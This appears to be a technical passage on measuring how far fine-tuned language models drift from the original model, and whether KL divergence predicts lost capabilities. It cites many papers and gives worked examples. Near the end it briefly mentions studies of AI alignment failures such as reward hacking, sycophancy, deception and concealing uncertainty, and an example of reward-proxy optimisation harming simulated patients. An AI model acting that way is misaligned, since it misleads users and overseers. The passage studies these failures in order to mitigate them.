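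Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct responses sampled once from π0. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained this way to follow instructions, moved 52 nats in forward KL, compared with 2.6 under GRPO, and forgot more. This happened even though, according to the calculation above, the responses come from the successful distribution closest to π0. Repeated training on a few fixed responses may have made them far too probable. Generating fresh responses at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting to little or none. A developer who fine-tunes on the model's own hedged answers may therefore need to regenerate them during training.

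Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. They also don't know whether the relationship holds in the largest models or in more varied kinds of writing. They didn't study reinforcement learning that reuses responses from an earlier version of the model.

### A weaker correlation in "Retaining by Doing"

Chen and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts capability loss in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained each model separately on instruction-following, MMLU and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), using GRPO and two kinds of fine-tuning. They then estimated forward KL on 100 test examples from the new task. Across all 18 trained models, the correlation between forward KL and average capability loss on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in that loss.

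GRPO always produced the smallest divergence and the smallest capability loss. But when Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers with fine-tuning on π0's own, the model with the larger divergence lost more capability in only two of six cases. After MMLU training, for example, the Qwen model diverged by 9.2 nats with the stronger model's answers and 3.0 with its own, but its scores on other tasks fell less with the stronger model's answers (11.9 points against 14.0).

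Combining the three tasks lowers the correlation considerably. Models trained on Countdown moved between 35 and 1,255 nats and those trained on MMLU between 0.4 and 48, yet their largest capability losses were similar. Calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.90 for Countdown, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.75 for instruction-following. These correlations are rough because each task has only six models, and they mainly reflect the gap between GRPO and fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that a developer shouldn't apply a safe limit in nats from one task to another.

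### Mixed results from training on documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked for the same relationship in models learning new facts from documents. The documents came from KUP, which contains invented news about changes in the world, and BioASQ, which contains biomedical text. For each model and document set, the researchers compared six training methods, measured the average KL divergence per token on the training documents, and correlated it with losses on IFEval and MATH.

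| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative correlations are weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' claim. With six models per condition, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn about the small samples. The positive correlations on KUP are equally weak evidence for the claim.

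Their other results show more clearly that a single KL figure for the whole model can't predict which abilities it will lose. After ordinary fine-tuning on KUP, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25.4 points on MATH but gained about one on MuSR, a different reasoning test. The abilities that had improved most between pretraining and the finished assistant generally declined most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between earlier improvement and later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the four models, and 0.56 for the fourth.

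The paper's title method, context distillation, trains the model to predict a sentence without the preceding text as well as the original model predicts it with that text, so the model has to absorb the information in the missing part. When the researchers limited losses on instruction-following, maths and coding to about five points each, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 44.2% accuracy on KUP's questions about the new facts with context distillation, compared with 36.3% with fine-tuning. The training loss is a KL divergence from the original model, but the original model sees more text, so minimising this loss doesn't keep the new model's predictions unchanged.

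### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Evolution strategies train a model without calculating gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes several copies of the model, adds random noise to the parameters of each, scores them on the task, and moves the original's parameters in the directions that improved the score. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this method and GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Countdown, and tested checkpoints on HellaSwag.

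With evolution strategies, accuracy on HellaSwag fell as KL divergence on Countdown rose. After the Countdown score had levelled off, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable and had no visible relationship with KL divergence.

GRPO caused almost no forgetting, so the lack of a correlation within GRPO isn't surprising. But GRPO also stayed stable over a broader range of KL divergence than evolution strategies covered, which is harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings. If the same curve applied to every algorithm, GRPO should have caused some forgetting at the higher divergences. Random noise in every parameter might damage old skills while barely affecting answers on the new task, though Abdi and colleagues didn't test this directly.

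They instead attribute the forgetting to larger and more widespread parameter changes. After 500 steps, the total change in the parameters was about 1,000 times as large with evolution strategies as with GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues found that parameter change predicted forgetting poorly, but none of their methods added noise to the whole network as evolution strategies do. They also found that reinforcement learning's updates appeared to be concentrated in a few parameters because of rounding in a low-precision number format, which can erase very small changes.

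### What could explain the disagreements

The table compares the tests on language models.

| Test | KL direction | Text used for KL | Parameters | Test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Forward | New task | 3 billion | Six benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Forward | 100 examples of the new task | 1 and 1.5 billion | Average of other tasks |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Not specified | Training documents | 7 and 8 billion | IFEval and MATH separately |
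| Abdi and colleagues | Not specified | New task | 1.5 billion | HellaSwag |

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used forward KL, so the direction of KL can't explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from the statistics used, because an R² of 0.71 for a quadratic curve corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, and a quadratic can fit a curved relationship that an ordinary correlation understates. Combining tasks with very different divergences could account for much of the rest. Estimating KL from only 100 examples adds noise, particularly when responses are long.

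The direction of the KL divergence might matter in the other two tests, because a model that nearly stops giving one kind of answer can have a modest reverse KL and a very large forward KL, as in the earlier hedging example. The choice of text may matter too. Divergence on a biomedical document measures changes in how the model continues that document, which may have little to do with how it answers users.

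Differences in model size don't account for the mixed results, because the same 7-billion-parameter model showed both positive and negative correlations. All the models are small by current standards, so the tests can't show whether the relationship is stronger or weaker in larger models.

The range of KL covered is a more likely explanation. A method that ranks models well when one has moved 3 nats and another 50 may fail when they have moved 45 and 50. Five versions of fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's IFEval score by 2.8 to 9.5 points on BioASQ and by 4.8 to 16.8 on KUP. Noise can more easily obscure smaller differences in forgetting. A narrow range could therefore turn a weak positive correlation negative by chance, but it wouldn't explain why GRPO remained stable at divergences where evolution strategies caused forgetting.

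None of the correlations is restricted to models that had learned the new task equally well. Longer training usually makes a model learn more, move further from π0 and forget more, so KL divergence could correlate with forgetting even if it gave the developer little information beyond how long the model had trained. For the hedging model, a stricter test would compare several models with adoption rates near 90% and check whether those furthest from π0 had lost the most capability. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of two methods at equal accuracy comes close to this test, and the models trained with reinforcement learning moved less and forgot less. But the two methods also differ in their training data and algorithm.

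For now, KL divergence on the new task seems useful for spotting a run that has moved unusually far from the original model, especially when a developer compares models trained on the same prompts. It is much less reliable for choosing between two similar runs. A later section includes constructed cases where models with equal KL divergence lose very different amounts of capability.

### Penalising KL on earlier data

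Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task partly because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to measure them all. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, took a different approach: they had the model generate text resembling its earlier training data, and penalised changes in its predictions on that text. Training on old data alongside new data is called replay. With replay, the training loss becomes

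$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

where L_new is the loss on the new task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and x is a piece of earlier or self-generated text.

KL on unrelated prompts measures something different from KL on the new task. To adopt a behaviour, a model has to change on prompts that call for it, so a KL penalty on those prompts resists the change the developer wants. On unrelated prompts, the adapted model can in principle match π0 exactly, so a penalty there needn't reduce adoption. Zero divergence on unrelated prompts also means that the model's answers to them haven't changed, which KL on the new task can only predict indirectly.

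Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To generate replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding the KL penalty on the replay text removed almost all of this drop. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. But training the model to predict that other text, instead of applying the penalty to it, increased forgetting, probably because it taught the model another distribution.

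By contrast, Padmanabhan and colleagues got inconsistent results from adding a KL penalty during fine-tuning on new documents. On KUP, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's IFEval score from 80.7 to 65.8, and fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 69.8. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with the penalty (64.9) than without it (68.1). The experiments used different models, data and penalty strengths, so they don't prove that the choice of text caused the difference.

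#### When replay works

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two very small models, one on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 20. They then trained both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The model trained on less text improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

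Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain mathematically why fine-tuning needs old data. They describe a model's output as a mixture with a share β of old behaviour and 1 − β of new behaviour. If old and new outputs never overlap, the divergence that fine-tuning on new data minimises is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

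where p_new is the distribution of the new data, q_β is the whole model and q_new is its new component. The first term is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model already reproduces it perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best value of β becomes λ. (Here λ is a share of the data, not the strength of a penalty.)

The same analysis finds that reinforcement learning can keep the old behaviour without replay, but this assumes that the target distribution already includes it. In that case, replay helps by making sure that small training batches contain some old examples. These divergences compare the model with a training target rather than with π0, so the result doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' claim. The mixture also has no prompts, whereas a real model can learn to answer thin-evidence questions differently without changing its other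 answers.

For the hedging model, the replay data should include conversations as well as ordinary text. Marek and colleagues' knowledge tests don't show whether text resembling pretraining data protects refusals or instruction-following, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that abilities acquired after pretraining were usually the most fragile. The developer could have π0 answer a varied set of coding, translation and safety prompts, then penalise the hedging model for diverging from π0 on those answers. The regression suite should use different prompts, since a model can stay close to π0 on the replayed prompts and still change on others.

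## Why equal KL divergence can mean unequal damage

Suppose model A starts every answer with "Thanks for asking", a phrase that π0 used to start one in every 1,000 responses. Its answers are otherwise unchanged, so its accuracy is the same, but its reverse KL from π0 is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Model B differs from π0 on only 2% of questions. On those, the probability of the right answer has fallen from 99% to 1%, and the probability of one particular wrong answer has risen from 1% to 99%. Each of these questions contributes 4.5 nats, so the average over all questions is only 0.09 nats, but model B has lost nearly two points of accuracy.

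Model A is 77 times as far from π0 as model B, yet only model B has got worse. If model A used its phrase in 3.5% of answers, the two models would be equally far from π0, and still only model B would be damaged. Several properties of KL divergence can produce mismatches like this, and they may explain some of the conflicting results in the previous section.

### Harmless and harmful changes cost the same

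KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on what they mean. Suppose π0 answers a question about a drug dose with "5 mg" 99% of the time and gives one other answer 1% of the time. If training swaps the two probabilities, the reverse KL is 4.5 nats whether the other answer is "5 milligrams" or "50 mg".

Harmless changes can also hide harmful ones. A model with both model A's phrase and model B's errors would be 7.0 nats from π0, which is hard to distinguish from model A's 6.9. Gao and colleagues similarly noted that some changes to a model raise its KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change could alter its behaviour substantially.

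Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares two methods of pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its parameters to zero. On school maths problems, both pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats per token from the original, but one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8 points. The most likely next token changed about equally often under both methods, so counting changed tokens wouldn't have identified the damaged model either. Felicio warns against assuming that these results for compression carry over to fine-tuning.

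### Averages hide rare and concentrated changes

Model B's errors look small because the average includes the 98% of questions on which nothing changed. The effect is stronger for rarer failures. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and training changes the model from refusing 99.9% of these requests to answering 99.9% of them. The divergence is 6.9 nats on each such prompt but 0.0007 nats averaged over all prompts, so a developer who saw only the average would probably conclude that nothing had changed.

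Averaging over tokens also hides how the divergence is spread across them. Felicio found that, for small changes, the share of positions where the most likely token changes grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose two models each diverge from π0 by 1 nat over a 100-token answer, one entirely at a single token and the other by 0.01 nats at every token. Both average 0.01 nats per token. But if the chance of a changed token is proportional to the square root of the divergence at that token, the second model will have ten times as many changed tokens, because 100 × √0.01 is 10 and √1 is 1.

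KL divergences measured on different models and texts are hard to compare. Felicio took pairs of compressed or otherwise altered models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, and checked whether the one with more changes also had the higher KL divergence. The KL ranking was wrong in 0.2% of pairs when both were copies of the same model tested on the same text, and in 10.8% of pairs across different models and texts.

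Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ranked only 1.3% of those pairs wrongly. But it also doesn't account for what the outputs mean. Model A's total variation from π0 is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, while model B's is 0.02.

### Prompts outside the sample

A KL figure describes only the prompts used to measure it. If a change affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the affected ones. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but it wouldn't help if the developer had left out a whole category of prompts. For example, if the hedging model had started answering Spanish questions in English, testing it only on English prompts wouldn't reveal the change.

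### Reverse and forward KL respond to different changes

Reverse KL averages over the adapted model's responses and forward KL averages over π0's, so each gives little weight to some changes that matter. The table gives the divergence on a single prompt for two possible changes.

| Change | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of answer that π0 gave 10% of the time falls to one in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |
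| A harmful answer that π0 gave once in a billion responses rises to 1% | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A developer who measured only forward KL could easily miss the new harmful answer. With reverse KL alone, the developer would see just a modest figure for the kind of answer that has practically disappeared.

Reverse KL also rises slowly as a response becomes less plausible under π0. If the adapted model writes nonsense in 1% of responses, and is 1,000 times as likely as π0 to write it, those responses add about 0.07 nats. If it is a million times as likely, they add only twice as much. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising the χ² divergence instead, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities rather than its logarithm, so going from 1,000 to a million times as likely would multiply the penalty by about 1,000. In a language model trained with each penalty,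 the median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 before training. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between KL runs, so it is weak evidence that χ² gives a higher reward, though the χ² runs were more consistent.

Training with reverse KL can preserve old abilities better than training with forward KL, even though forward KL penalises a model more for missing parts of its training target. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented a new task. They trained a simple model until it had mostly learned the new curve. When the model could form only one bell curve, its overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. When it could form two, the overlap fell by 0.12 with forward KL and hardly at all with reverse KL.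 Real language models are probably more like the second case. The simulation is about which objective to train with, not which distance to report, because its divergences compare the model with its training target rather than with π0.

### Long answers and long tasks

The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so a slight change in wording can produce a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.5 nats for a 50-token answer and 20 nats for a 2,000-token program. Neither total means the response is worse. Response length may help explain why the models that Chen and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles moved much further in KL divergence than those trained on exam questions, although the two groups' largest capability losses were similar.

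Dividing the KL by length or by the number of steps can also mislead, because small errors can compound. Suppose π0 makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of an agent's steps and the adapted model does so in 1%. The reverse KL is only 0.014 nats per step, but over a task of 100 steps the chance of making no serious mistakes falls from 90% to 37%. Adding up the steps gives 1.4 nats, which reflects the damage more clearly but is still much less than the KL from model A's harmless phrase.

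Laidlaw and colleagues showed small policy changes compounding in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Their proxy reward favoured spending less on insulin. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the original at each step, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The researchers then compared two kinds of KL penalty. One limited the change in the doses chosen in each situation, and the other also limited the change in which situations the policy reached.

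| Policy | True reward (thousands; higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| Trained with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Trained with KL penalty on doses | −73.4 |
| Trained with KL penalty on situations and doses | −48.9 |

Penalising changes in individual doses prevented a disaster but left the patients no better off than before training. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response. They expect the penalties to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but did not test any. For a coding agent, a developer can measure both the divergence of each step and outcomes such as how often the agent ends up with a broken build.

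### Part of the distance measures success

On prompts where the developer wants the new behaviour, a KL divergence of zero would mean that training had failed. As calculated earlier, a model that goes from hedging 10% of the time to 95% must have a KL divergence of at least 1.99 nats from π0 on those prompts. If π0 had hedged only 0.1% of the time, the minimum would be 6.4 nats. A behaviour that was rarer before training therefore requires more divergence, even if learning it does no more harm.

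Two models with the same KL divergence from π0 may have needed different amounts of it to adopt the new behaviour. Suppose both are 3 nats from π0 on thin-evidence prompts, but one hedges 95% of the time and the other 50%. Subtracting the minimum divergence needed to reach each hedging rate leaves 1.0 nats for the first model and 2.5 for the second. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remainder still includes harmless changes, so it doesn't measure damage.

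### Measuring KL on unrelated prompts

A model can adopt a behaviour without changing on unrelated prompts. For the hedging model, these might be requests to write code, translate a letter or summarise a meeting. A rise in divergence on these prompts can't be a sign of successful adoption, so it is easier to interpret than a rise on thin-evidence prompts. It may also be a sign of over-application, since a model that hedges about working code will diverge from π0 on coding prompts.

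The KL penalties described in the previous section had mixed results, but a later test had better ones. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with training on data similar to the model's original training data, and reported almost no forgetting and only slightly less learning on the new task than with ordinary fine-tuning. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the model learned slightly more than with ordinary fine-tuning and still forgot substantially less.

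Measuring KL divergence on unrelated prompts solves only one of the problems above. Model A adds its phrase to code and translations too, so it would still be 6.9 nats from π0. The average would still hide model B's errors, and the sample could still leave out the prompts where the damage occurred.

Measuring divergence on each prompt separately shows differences that the average hides. Suppose the developer measures both models on 2,000 prompts and sorts the results. Model A would have the same divergence on every prompt, which suggests a change of habit that applies everywhere. Model B would have a divergence of 4.5 nats on about 40 prompts and zero on the rest, and reading a few of those 40 would reveal the wrong answers. The pattern alone doesn't prove damage, because a model that only switched to writing "5 milligrams" on 40 prompts could produce it too.

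### Training on another model's outputs

Experiments from 2026 examined how surprising the training data is to the model, a quantity related to KL divergence. A text is surprising if the model gives it a low probability. *MixSD* (2026), a method for teaching models new facts, starts from the hypothesis that learning surprising tokens causes forgetting because it requires changes that disrupt what the model already does.

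The 2026 experiments cast doubt on this as a general explanation. Researchers trained several student models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on competition maths, which requires long reasoning. The loss was only weakly related to how low a probability the student assigned to the teacher's answers. Weak teachers don't fully explain the loss either, since Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

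In a second test, the students trained on lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher. These lists were more surprising to the students than the chat answers, yet they did much less damage. This suggests that surprise isn't the main cause of the damage, but the lists also differ from the chat answers in other ways, such as subject and length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

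The researchers tentatively concluded that the students had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance. Those answers were unrelated to the maths benchmarks, which suggests that much of the ability was still there. In another experiment, students learned to talk like a pirate from answers they had written themselves under a pirate prompt. They lost little except on IFEval, which checks details of style, so a large change in manner needn't damage reasoning.

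Another experiment shows that the choice of prompts matters. The researchers labelled half of the training examples "mode A" and the other half "mode B", and put the teacher's style only in mode B. The Qwen students later did badly on maths when the system prompt specified mode B, but not when it specified mode A. A developer who measured KL divergence only in mode A would probably have found little sign of the damage. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with full fine-tuning instead of small add-on updates got worse in both modes.

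#### Surprise is not KL divergence

These results don't show that KL divergence fails to predict damage, because surprise is a different quantity. If q is the distribution that produced the training text, the average surprise of that text to π0 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log \pi_0(y|x)\big]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows exactly how it was produced. A random three-digit number has an entropy of log 900, or about 6.8 nats. If π0 would also have picked such numbers at random, the KL divergence is zero, but each number is still 6.8 nats of surprise. The number lists may have been surprising mainly for this reason.

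The KL term in the equation also compares π0 with the training data, whereas the divergence in earlier sections compares π0 with the adapted model. The two can differ, because a model that trains for ten steps on very unusual text may hardly move from π0. To test the divergence used in earlier sections, the researchers would have had to measure how far each student moved, preferably on prompts like those in the maths benchmarks.

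### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence is still useful because it takes little compute and can detect changes that no benchmark covers. If training made a model's letters of condolence much colder, a regression suite might well have no test for it, but the divergence on such letters would rise.

KL divergence is also continuous, so it can give an early warning of damage. Suppose the probability of a right answer falls from 99% to 60%. At temperature 0 the model still answers correctly, so its score doesn't change, but its reverse KL is already 1.2 nats. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends measuring a compressed model's distance from the original as well as its accuracy. In its experiments, KL divergence correlated well with the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong.

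A small enough divergence guarantees that accuracy changes little. The square-root bound on reward gains from an earlier section also applies to losses, so average accuracy on the sampled prompts can't change by more than √(KL/2). For model B's 0.09 nats, this allows a change of up to 21 points, which is too loose to be much use. Limiting the change to one point would require a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per response. An adapted model might achieve that on unrelated prompts with very short answers, but is unlikely to on prompts with long answers.

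The objections are weakest when a developer compares runs that use the same method, starting model and prompts. Gao and colleagues found clean trends within a single method, and Felicio's rankings were almost always right within one model and text. If five runs of the hedging model are about 0.3 nats from π0 on unrelated prompts and a sixth is at 4, the sixth is worth investigating. The cause may be damage, a bug or a new stock phrase, and it is best to start by reading the prompts with the highest divergence.

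Those prompts can also improve the regression suite. If many of them ask for translations, the developer can add translation tests to check whether quality has fallen. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts is still worth trying, because it is useful if it reduces measured losses, even when some nats do more harm than others. A fixed limit, such as 5 nats, is much harder to defend as proof that a model is undamaged. Model B would pass that limit easily, and model A would fail it.

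## Choosing a checkpoint from adoption and loss together

A limit in nats can't show that a model is undamaged, so the developer has to weigh adoption directly against losses on the regression suite. They usually have many checkpoints to choose from, because they can save many during a training run and repeat the run with other settings.

The developer first varies the strength of training by changing its length, the learning rate, the share of hedging examples in the data, or the weight of the KL penalty. The developer then scores every checkpoint for adoption on held-out prompts and for loss relative to π0, and removes any checkpoint that another beats on both scores. The remaining checkpoints form the adoption–loss frontier, along which more adoption always comes with more loss.

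For the loss score, the developer can use the largest fall in any category. If the categories have different limits, the developer can divide each fall by that category's limit and use the largest result, so a score above 1 means that at least one category has exceeded its limit. Needless hedging should be one of the categories, so that a model can't reach the top of the frontier by hedging every answer.

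Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run can differ from the final model of a run half as long. A few complete short runs are therefore worth including.

### Five checkpoints and two rules

The figures in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Adoption on held-out prompts | Change in worst category (points) | Reverse KL (nats) |
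|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | −0.3 | 2 |
| B | 81% | −0.8 | 5 |
| C | 88% | −1.1 | 4 |
| D | 93% | −4.0 | 9 |
| E | 90% | −4.5 | 3 |

D has higher adoption than E and a smaller loss, so E is not on the frontier, which consists of A, B, C and D. Yet a developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest adoption within a KL limit of 4 nats would pick E. They would pick E with any limit from 3 nats to just under 9, A with a lower limit, and D with a higher one. No KL limit would lead them to pick C, which has nearly as much adoption as E and about a quarter of the loss.

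Checkpoint C has the highest adoption of those with no category down more than 1.5 points. Any limit from 1.1 points to just under 4 would lead to the same choice, which is reassuring if the developer isn't sure exactly how much loss users would tolerate.

A third approach is to combine the two scores. Kim and colleagues aimed to maximise the gain in alignment minus the average loss of capability, which weights the two equally. If the loss in the worst category replaces the average, D scores highest, because moving from C to D adds 5 points of adoption for 2.9 points of loss. C scores highest only if a point of loss counts as much as between about 1.7 and 23 points of adoption. Few developers could say how many points of hedging are worth a point of coding ability, so a limit on each category is easier to defend.

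Measurement error can change which checkpoints are on the frontier. D's loss is half a point smaller than E's, and on a test of 1,000 questions a difference that small could easily reverse. The developer should keep the removed checkpoints on the plot, with confidence intervals, and treat near-ties as ties.

### Comparing methods at equal adoption

A training method can appear to preserve capability only because it teaches less of the new behaviour. Checkpoint A has the smallest capability loss in the table, but it fails to hedge on more than a third of the prompts that call for hedging. To tell whether one method is better than another, the developer should compare checkpoints with about the same adoption, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with new-task accuracy in *RL's Razor*.

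Merging a trained model with the original and restricting its updates with LoRA both reduced forgetting, but the model also learned somewhat less. Thede and colleagues traced this trade-off on legal data by varying the weight given to the trained model in merging and the rank in LoRA, which sets the size of the add-on that LoRA trains. They plotted average forgetting against performance on legal tasks.

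With both settings, forgetting and legal gains rose and fell together. On Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the learning rate also reduced both, at all three ranks tested. Several other merging formulas changed the shape of the trade-off but didn't remove it. Applying DPO to an already merged model didn't remove it either, though it recovered some of the legal performance and kept some of the protection.

The evidence is strongest for the Llama model because it gained the most from ordinary fine-tuning. Its LegalBench score rose by 9.6%, compared with 1.2% for the Qwen model and 1.5% for the Gemma model. Developers can use these settings to trade adoption of the new behaviour against forgetting, but a lower figure for forgetting is not enough to show that the trade-off itself has improved.

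#### Choosing the preference data

Kim and colleagues claim such an improvement from training on a selected 5% of a set of human preference pairs. They favour pairs where π0 has no strong preference between the two responses, the responses are similar in length, and the vocabulary differs from that of general-capability datasets. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B trained to be more helpful. Gain is the rise in pair accuracy, which, as explained earlier, doesn't measure how the model behaves when sampled.

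| Training data | Gain (points) | Average capability loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3.76 | 5.35 |
| Random 5% | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| 5% on which several reward models agree most | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| 5% chosen by Kim and colleagues' method | 4.61 | 0.86 |

Training on a random 5% of the data removed more than half of the loss and kept 84% of the gain. Much of the difference between the first and last rows could therefore come from training less. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they have the same amount of data and the same gain, and differ only in the loss.

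The advantage over random selection is mostly in the gain. The two losses differ by 1.23 points, but 1.1 of those points come from HumanEval, where the difference is nine of 164 programming problems. The selected model also fell 2.1 points on IFEval, which the average does not show, so it would fail the 1.5-point limit used above. Kim and colleagues trained two models, each once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and IFEval scores fell by more than 1.5 points in three of the four cases.

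Their results on response length may be the most useful for the hedging model. They divided the pairs into fifths by how much the two responses differed in length. Training on the fifth with the smallest differences gained 3.20 points and lost 0.38, while training on the fifth with the largest gained 3.12 and lost 2.19. Hedged answers tend to be longer, so the developer could try pairing each one with an unhedged answer of similar length.

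#### Removing part of each update

Sun and colleagues change the training update instead of the data. They calculate the gradient of the loss on small samples of general data, which gives the directions in which changing the parameters would affect general abilities most. They then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. If g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the general-data gradients, the update uses

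$$\tilde g = g-UU^{\top}g$$

This leaves the loss on the general data unchanged for a very small step, but larger steps can change it. The method also doesn't directly protect abilities that the samples leave out. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness data, Qwen2.5-7B still lost much of its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding truthfulness data restored the accuracy.

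Their main measure is the average percentage change across ten safety and capability benchmarks. For models trained by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, removing the overlap raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But, as with CapTrack's percentages, benchmarks with low starting scores have a very large effect on the average. The Llama model began at 1.9% on SimpleQA, fell to 0.28% with ordinary training, and reached 3.28% with the new method. That three-point difference adds 15.8 points to the average, more than Llama's whole improvement of 13.3 points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

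The individual scores for Qwen give a better comparison, because the average of its four safety scores was almost the same with ordinary training (88.4) as with the new method (87.8). IFEval fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training but only to 64.0 with the new method. MMLU fell more with the new method, by 2.9 points compared with 1.4. This is good evidence that the new method has a better trade-off for following instructions, but its MMLU loss would still breach a 1.5-point limit. In a separate comparison of supervised fine-tuning alone, the new method also took longer, 2 hours 56 minutes compared with 1 hour 49 minutes.

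### What counted as a fix in the automated-researcher study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods and chose among them using both a safety score and a capability check. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, without using a stronger model's answers.

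Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{s(\pi)-s(\pi_0)}{1-s(\pi_0)}$$

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies k values together and takes the k-th root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 43%. A method that closes 90% of two gaps and none of the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

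The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For concealing uncertainty, the failure closest to the running example, Chen and colleagues report that the best of 188 methods closed 39%.

The study also failed a method for losing capability, whatever its safety score, if its 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval lay entirely below the original model's. Each benchmark had only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals were wide and a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before failing. Testing the difference between two scores directly would have detected a drop of about 9 or 10 points on 200 prompts, and comparing the models question by question would probably have detected smaller drops.

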